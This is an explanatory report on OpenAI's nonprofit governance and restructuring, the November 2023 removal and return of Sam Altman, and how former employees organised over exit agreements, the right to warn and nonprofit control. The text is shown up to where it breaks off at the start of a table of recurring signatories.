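# How current and former OpenAI employees organised over the company's governance and restructuring

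## What was OpenAI's structure, and what did the company want to change?

OpenAI, the Californian company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. Since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit company under the charity's control, an unusual legal structure that it designed for itself. In late 2024 its leaders planned to end that control. A group of former employees fought the plan in a federal court and before the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Current employees also had leverage and sometimes used it for the opposite purpose.

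### How a charity can own a business

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and nobody can take its profits for themselves. The law requires it to use its assets for the charitable purpose stated in its founding documents. It can own a for-profit subsidiary, choose the subsidiary's directors and collect a share of its earnings, as long as it uses the money for that purpose. The subsidiary can sell stakes to investors, which the nonprofit cannot do.

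The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act with loyalty and care for someone else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty mostly to its shareholders. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the nonprofit's directors owe it to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", whom the attorney general represents under Delaware law.

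OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its articles of incorporation rule out "the private gain of any person". Former employees, legal scholars and nonprofit representatives based their case on those words in Not for Private Gain (2025), their open letter to the two attorneys general in April 2025 (the April letter). They argued that building AGI is one way to pursue the purpose, not the purpose itself. On that reading, a decision that helps OpenAI build AGI first can still breach its articles.

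### From laboratory to capped profit

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, later its chief executive, and Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla. Donors committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) put the amount received at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus cloud computing credits.

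The founders chose a charity because they did not want Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, to build AGI first and own it. But they also needed to hire people whom Google could pay very well. This created a tension between the mission and the staff's financial interests before OpenAI had any staff. In a 2015 message quoted in the April letter, Altman proposed a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

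In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page or so of principles for carrying out its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In it, OpenAI promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

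Both sides of the later dispute could quote the Charter. OpenAI's critics liked the line that the company would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. OpenAI preferred the line that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The company issued newer principles in 2026, which index.vn compared with the Charter and found vaguer in their commitments, but California's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the 2018 text.

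Building cutting-edge AI turned out to be expensive. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, says that its 2020 language model GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, more than any charity was going to get from donors. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary called OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company, which was a structure it had invented to raise the money.

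Investors and employees would share in the subsidiary's profits up to a limit, and everything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. A limit that high matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale, which OpenAI was planning for. It expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so nearly all of the value would go to the nonprofit if that happened.

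The cap dealt with money. Other terms dealt with who decided, and in whose interest:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.
- Only a minority of that board could hold a financial stake at any one time, and directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, for instance on payouts.
- Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the Charter came first, even at the cost of some or all of their stake.

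The operating agreement said that the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). On its own, the Charter was a statement of principles on a website, but the agreement wrote those principles into the company's duties. In a follow-up to the April letter, Not for Private Gain argued that the two attorneys general could enforce those duties.

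The nonprofit also moved some of its assets into the new company in 2019. According to OpenAI's letter to California, it received in return a capped stake, valued by an independent appraisal, in addition to its right to everything above the caps. From then on, the nonprofit's wealth was mainly its claims on the company it controlled. The company soon raised over $100 million in a first round, then $1 billion from Microsoft.

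### What Altman told the Senate

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman testified before the US Senate. He told the senators that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission, and he described the safeguards that did the work:

- The nonprofit, a public charity, fully controls the for-profit business.
- Each director must act in furtherance of the mission, whose principal beneficiary is humanity and not OpenAI's investors.
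- A majority of the board is independent, and the independent directors hold no equity.
- Binding legal commitments cap the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit keeps the rest.
- The nonprofit alone governs AGI.

The last item concerns OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had by then announced a further investment of several billion dollars. The contract gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology but, according to the April letter, not to AGI. Once OpenAI had built such a system, the charity's board would decide who could use it and on what terms. In the written testimony, which OpenAI has published, Altman gave this as one reason to regard the company as independent of its largest investor.

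### The plan of December 2024

Press reports of a restructuring began in September 2024, and OpenAI set out its plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leadership and staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".

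A PBC is a for-profit company with a stated public aim, in this case OpenAI's mission. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and that public aim. The law gives them a great deal of room in how they do this. OpenAI's 2019 documents, by contrast, had ranked the mission above profit.

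The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) noted that OpenAI stopped short of writing that the nonprofit would lose control, but there is little doubt that the company meant this. Fortune (2024) took the announcement to mean that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role, and the Delaware Department of Justice later described the initial proposal as one that would remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business. Altman had given nonprofit control as the first of his safeguards in 2023, but OpenAI now treated it as a limitation, complaining in the announcement that the existing structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit".

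On the other safeguards, the April letter said that the directors running the business would have no duty to the public that an attorney general could enforce, that AGI would by default belong to the PBC, and that the profit caps would reportedly be removed. It said only that outsiders did not know whether the PBC's board would have an independent majority or whether the promise to stop and assist a rival would survive, and OpenAI had made no public commitment on either. These were opponents' readings of a plan that left many details open.

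### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed more capital. Its 2019 estimate of $10 billion looked small now that rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars between them. In its letter to California, OpenAI wrote that Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion, and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion. In December 2024, the company wrote that investors wanted to back it but, for sums of this size, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

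OpenAI also cited recruitment as a reason to restructure. In its letter to California, it wrote that competitors were offering the best researchers lucrative pay packages, while it had no "traditional and easy-to-understand equity" to offer. A researcher could easily value shares in Google or Meta, but OpenAI could offer only a capped claim on profits it had warned it might never make.

OpenAI told California that many potential investors in its recent funding rounds had declined because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. The company was trying to persuade a regulator, and it named none of the investors who had declined. But its opponents also believed that investors had set conditions. The April letter cites press reports that recent investments depended on removing the profit cap.

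All three rested on a claim about the mission. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable purpose would end up with AGI, and the public would be worse off than under a weaker version of OpenAI's structure. Anyone who accepts that claim has a reason to give up some safeguards for money.

OpenAI's argument about capital and recruits supported issuing ordinary shares without a cap, but not necessarily ending nonprofit control. The company repeated the argument in May 2025, in the same letter to California, to support a revised plan under which the nonprofit *kept* control. By then at least, it cannot have thought that raising money was impossible with a charity in charge. One reason in the December announcement did bear directly on control. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not allow the board to give direct weight to what investors wanted. That was true,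 and the 2019 structure was meant to work that way.

### Why two states had a say

OpenAI could not make the change on its own authority. It was incorporated in Delaware, so the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, oversaw its charity. She opened a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published a plan, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the finances.

Under California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, the state's attorney general oversees charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both. The Markup reported that a deputy of Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to the company on 6 December 2024, reminding it that its articles "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose. The deputy also asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI proposed to transfer them.

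Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI alone was worth at least $30 billion. He wanted an outcome like that of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The April letter's signatories thought no sum of money could serve the charity's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies, so even a fair price would not have resolved their objection.

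The decision rested with two state officials, so OpenAI and its former employees both addressed their arguments to them. Frazier, a legal scholar, thought it a flaw in American law that two state officials could make a decision of this size, and proposed a federal charter for AI laboratories instead.

### The main dates

- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC to run the business.
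- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control after all. The for-profit will still become a PBC.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes the change, known as the recapitalization, after both attorneys general agree not to object. In OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company gives the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake and control of the PBC's board.
- 18 May 2026: a jury in Oakland, California, finds that Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI over its turn to profit. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to DW.
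- 8 June 2026: OpenAI discloses that it has confidentially filed the registration document for a stock-market listing, with no decision on timing, as reported by Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

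## Why did most staff side with Sam Altman against the nonprofit board in 2023?

In November 2023, six months after Altman praised nonprofit control to the Senate, four of the nonprofit's directors used that control to dismiss him as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. This was the first mass action by OpenAI's employees over governance, and they took it to overrule the nonprofit.

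### The dismissal

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

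The board's reasons for removing Altman became much clearer in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing, Fortune (2026) reported. She had already said in December 2023 that the issue was trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023), but the two overlapped. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published part of McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three concerned safety reviews of GPT-4 models. By her account, Altman misdescribed two reviews and did not disclose that a test in India had gone ahead without one. Another incident was that he did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT.

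Sutskever had also sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

Employees heard almost none of this at the time. At noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman he was fired and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, got 10 to 15 minutes' warning. The board also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers.

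### From Saturday to Tuesday

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary where they could work.

At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained Altman's dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival laboratory, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger, and the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles.

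On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision to remove Altman. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and members of his team.

The staff letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they reinstate Altman and Brockman and resign. They warned that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary if the board refused (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, also signed.

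The letter accused the board of telling executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, its only accusation about the mission itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the passage from a copy obtained by the Associated Press. Sutskever later confirmed under oath that Toner had said something to that effect. This was a defensible reading of the charitable purpose, since the company was only a means to it, but it was about the worst thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

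By Tuesday evening Altman, the remaining directors and Microsoft had agreed on a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind Altman's dismissal who kept a seat. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. But neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct, according to Meyer (2023) in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

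### How many signed

The number of signatures rose through Monday, which explains most of the differences between published figures. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the most clearly dated count, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. Field put the total at more than 750 in a 2026 account, so a few people may have signed later. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

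By Monday's count, about 23 people had not signed the letter. There seems to be no reliable list of them and no breakdown of signatures by team, so it is unproven that safety researchers held back more than others. Not all of them held back, since Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, signed. Her reasons are some of the most informative evidence about that week.

### Why the threat was credible

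The nonprofit controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its researchers and engineers, but it could not make them stay. Before November 2023, any one of them could have found another job, but leaving alone would have meant losing colleagues, computing power and an unfinished project. Moving to Microsoft together would have avoided most of these losses. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held rights to its technology short of AGI, so staff could have continued much of their work there.

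Microsoft was serious about paying to hire OpenAI's staff. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity (shares they had been promised but did not yet fully own). Heath reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had put the figure in a text message at $25 billion, or $29 billion if Microsoft also paid for Sutskever's vested shares. Even the lower figure averages more than $30 million for each of 770 people, although senior staff held far more than the average.

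It is less clear how much of this the signatories knew. In the passage quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", which leaves open what would happen to their equity.

The employees never had to carry out their threat. Their letter said they "may choose to resign", which committed them to nothing, and signing it was a much smaller step than resigning. Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have left. Nadella took the danger seriously, testifying that he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", as The American Bazaar reported, and that some might go to Google or to Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said in testimony covered by Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

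The directors were harder to pressure. Early on Monday, when Altman asked Murati by text whether it was time to send them the employees' letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter" and that they "don't care if everyone quits". By Tuesday night they had given in. In the meantime, they had lost Sutskever's support and received a letter from almost all the employees, and the largest investor was ready to hire them all. It is unclear from the testimony which of these mattered most.

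### What moved the signatories

The best-supported explanation is that staff feared OpenAI would fall apart, because two signatories gave that reason under oath. Sutskever said he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Campbell told the jury that she had wanted to keep the company from disintegrating, Business Insider reported in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She expected that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, and she signed the threat to move there in the hope of preventing it.

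Two people out of 747 are a small sample, and neither was neutral. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a critic of the company, and Sutskever still held a stake in it. But their explanation accounts for why people with doubts about Altman signed, which loyalty alone does not. The letter worked rather like a bank run. Each signature made the company more likely to collapse if the board held out, which gave the next person a better reason to sign, whatever they thought of the original decision.

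The board's silence made this worse, because employees had no account of what Altman had done to weigh against the danger they faced. The signatories attacked "the process" by which the board had dismissed him, and Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either. Toner was still declining to discuss specifics in December.

Murati also kept quiet about the reasons for the dismissal. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and early on Monday she texted him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the texts and the memo support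 her main point. Employees who saw Murati's name at the top of the letter did not know that she had helped build the case against Altman. In her deposition, Murati stood by her criticisms of him and described them as "completely management related".

At least some staff sided with Altman out of loyalty. Scott's email is good evidence of this because he wrote it during the weekend, before the letter circulated and before Microsoft made its public offer, although he was describing what he had heard. Employees also posted hearts and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media. Sutskever, who had badly misjudged this loyalty, testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

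One possible reason is that staff stood to make money from a share sale that Altman's dismissal put at risk. When the board acted, OpenAI was in the last stages of a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees of a private company sell shares to investors. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal left the sale in doubt. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on track after his return, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock or possibly more. If current employees had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The real average would probably have been lower, since some of the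 sellers were likely to be outside investors, but many people still expected this money within weeks.

The share sale gave employees a strong motive to side with Altman and probably had some influence, but there is no direct evidence of how many acted on that motive. Neither Campbell nor Sutskever gave it as a reason. Sutskever, whose vested shares were worth about $4 billion, denied under oath that he had worried about losing his equity, though such denials are weak evidence.

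The evidence that staff were pressured is mixed. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", but this is second-hand. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, but she did not work among them. The texts are stronger evidence that management was involved in the campaign. Altman was discussing when to send the employees' letter before the board received it, and Murati told Scott that Sutskever had signed "our petition". None of this shows that anyone signed against their will, but it does mean that employees did not organise the letter entirely on their own, and that anyone who left their name off it was refusing a request from their own bosses.

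### Control without staff

The nonprofit's legal control was never in doubt that week. No court overruled the directors, and investors could not vote them out. The directors could have kept their seats, but the structure did not stop staff from leaving, which would have left the board without a working company to control.

Investors could influence the outcome without votes. Microsoft had no seat on the board, yet Altman discussed candidates for the new one with its executives by text. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Summers joined the board anyway. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella has denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. McCauley's impression, according to People Matters, was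 that Nadella wanted the old leadership back. His offer of jobs to everyone at OpenAI made that the most likely result, whether or not he asked for it. Afterwards, he welcomed a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

The employees had learned that they could defeat their own board in a few days if nearly all of them acted together and a rich employer was ready to hire them. They had much less say over what came next. Altman and Microsoft texted about the new directors without including the employees whose threat had created the vacancies. In March 2024 the new board announced the investigation's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and it gave him back his seat. Campbell, who had signed for the sake of safety, was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. She left later that year, when OpenAI dissolved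 her team.

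## How did departing staff become an organised group from 2024?

Campbell was one of many people who left OpenAI's safety and policy teams in 2024. They left separately, for different reasons, and at first had no plan to act together. By the end of April 2025, 18 former employees had put their names to at least one of three public documents criticising the company. They were connected mainly by a contract that OpenAI asked people to sign when they left and by a law professor who offered to help them for free.

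### The departures

William Saunders left in February 2024. He was a research engineer on the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting since 2022, left in April. In mid-May the Superalignment team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which still had about 25 people, according to Fortune (2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists eight more safety researchers who had left by late August: the co-founder John Schulman, Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns, Yuri Burda, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

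Leike gave the fullest public explanation at the time. In posts quoted in Newsio's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's serious risk* (2024), he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He thought the company was not on course to solve the safety problems ahead of it. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing resources to this work, and Not for Private Gain later accused it of breaking that promise.

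Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had been thinking of leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, but that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". Carroll Wainwright, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), left in June. He said that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", and he doubted that the board could control the for-profit. His reasons were the closest to the issues in the later fight over the restructuring. Leike and Kokotajlo complained mainly about the company's priorities and conduct, not its legal form.

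The only count of these departures comes from Kokotajlo, who estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August. He was a critic who had left four months earlier, so the figures are rough, but OpenAI's published reply gave no others. The figures exclude staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and some of the 16 had moved to other teams to do similar work. Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up".

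### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an unusual exit agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen the agreement, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison that anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. They had already earned this equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

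OpenAI made the threat in the paperwork it gave people when they left. One letter said that anyone with vested units, OpenAI's term for its equity, had to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", according to a Vox passage quoted by Hasnain. OpenAI gave some people only a week to choose between signing and losing their equity, according to Gizmodo's summary of the documents that Vox obtained. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer had told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

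Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said so publicly on 11 May 2024 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, adding that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, quotes him as saying that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, though he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was a bit scared of media attention.

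According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, nobody had heard of the agreements before because, until Kokotajlo, "everyone signed, and then they could not talk about it". "Everyone" may be too strong, since someone could have refused and kept quiet. But the agreements did stay secret in the way he describes, because only a person willing to lose the money could safely reveal the terms.

Piper published her first article on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation. By her account, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

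Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that holds OpenAI's equity, and those papers contained broad powers over what people had earned. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew, since a chief executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause. But Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", so by his account the company had known about the problem for several weeks before Vox reported it.

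### What OpenAI released people from

OpenAI backed down within days. In a memo to former employees, it confirmed that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI did not release anyone from the confidentiality agreements they had signed when they joined. Former staff could now say that the company was reckless, but they still risked a lawsuit if they used inside information to prove it. Kokotajlo had this problem in June, when the hosts of a New York Times podcast pressed him for examples and he struggled to give any.

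The number of people the release affected is unclear. AIWI cites a LessWrong post's estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, and it found five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The others may well have received the same memo and seen no reason to announce it.

The exit agreements gave former employees a shared grievance. Even those who disagreed about how dangerous AGI was could agree that OpenAI should not have threatened their savings to keep them quiet, and they had documents showing that it had. The affair also damaged their trust in Altman. Markov later told a court that he believed Altman had lied to staff about his part in it, and that this had led him to stop trusting Altman on other subjects.

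The release also made it easier for them to organise. While the agreement was secret, former colleagues could not safely ask one another whether they had signed it or wanted to do something about it.

### "Right to Warn"

The first joint action came 18 days after the Vox article, on 4 June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021. The New York Times, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, described a group that had "rallied in recent days".

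Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor who had represented Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. He approached Kokotajlo after the Vox article and offered to work for free. Other former employees were contacting Kokotajlo at the time, and he referred them to Lessig, telling them, "If you feel similarly to me, here's a good lawyer". Former employees had each been weighing their own legal risk, but Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was now representing 15 of them, five more than the week before.

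The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
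- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle, the most ambitious, was that employees should be free to go straight to the public until a proper anonymous channel existed. The signatories accepted that employees should try that channel first once it was in place. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

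Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories came from OpenAI. Four were current employees, who all signed anonymously. Of the seven former employees, two signed anonymously and five gave their names: Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Saunders, Wainwright and Jacob Hilton. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

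OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate". It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April and to a new safety committee.

In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton was sympathetic but complained that the signatories gave few specifics and said little about what safe development would involve. He found one concrete allegation in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. This may be the unreviewed test in India that McCauley later described under oath, in which case the allegation had more substance than Newton could have known. His criticism was still fair on the evidence he had. As he acknowledged, confidentiality agreements partly explain the lack of detail, but readers could not check what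 the agreements concealed.

The group formed around the right to speak and took up nonprofit control only after OpenAI proposed to end it. The signatories had not asked OpenAI to preserve that control. They wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight, and OpenAI's was the best-known such structure in the industry. Within a year, four of the five named OpenAI signatories were defending that structure in court. The two positions are compatible, since a safeguard that is too weak to rely on can still be worth keeping.

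### The complaint to the securities regulator

The next challenge to the exit agreements relied on existing law rather than the voluntary promises that "Right to Warn" had asked companies to make. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investments and protects people who report violations to it. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the letter public on 13 July, using a copy from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

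*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published by Kohn's firm, KKC, lists four alleged violations. The ban on criticism had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees also needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

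Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for all the improper ones, and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report. His case was simpler to prove than that of the "Right to Warn" signatories, because he could show what the contracts required by producing them, without revealing anything about OpenAI's technology or persuading anyone that it was dangerous.

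The complainants are still anonymous, so the public can't tell whether any of them signed "Right to Warn". Kohn said the SEC had responded, but there is no public record of an investigation or penalty.

The complaint had more visible effects in Congress. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. That October, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, which recognises employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC. In May 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to make such restrictive agreements unenforceable, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote its account. California adopted protections for AI whistleblowers in September 2025.

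### Who kept signing

OpenAI announced its restructuring plan in December 2024. Twelve former employees responded on 11 April 2025 by asking the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case. Ten former employees signed the letter to the two attorneys general, which its organisers published on 23 April.

*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists the twelve names on the brief: Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger, Carroll Wainwright, William Saunders, Rosie Campbell, Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Richard Ngo and Neil Chowdhury. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry were also among the ten names on the April letter. The other five were Scott Aaronson, Page Hedley, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar.

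Counting the five named OpenAI signatories of "Right to Warn", that makes 18 different people. Eleven of them signed only one of the three documents. The other seven form the recurring core:

| Name | Years at OpenAI | Field | Signed | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
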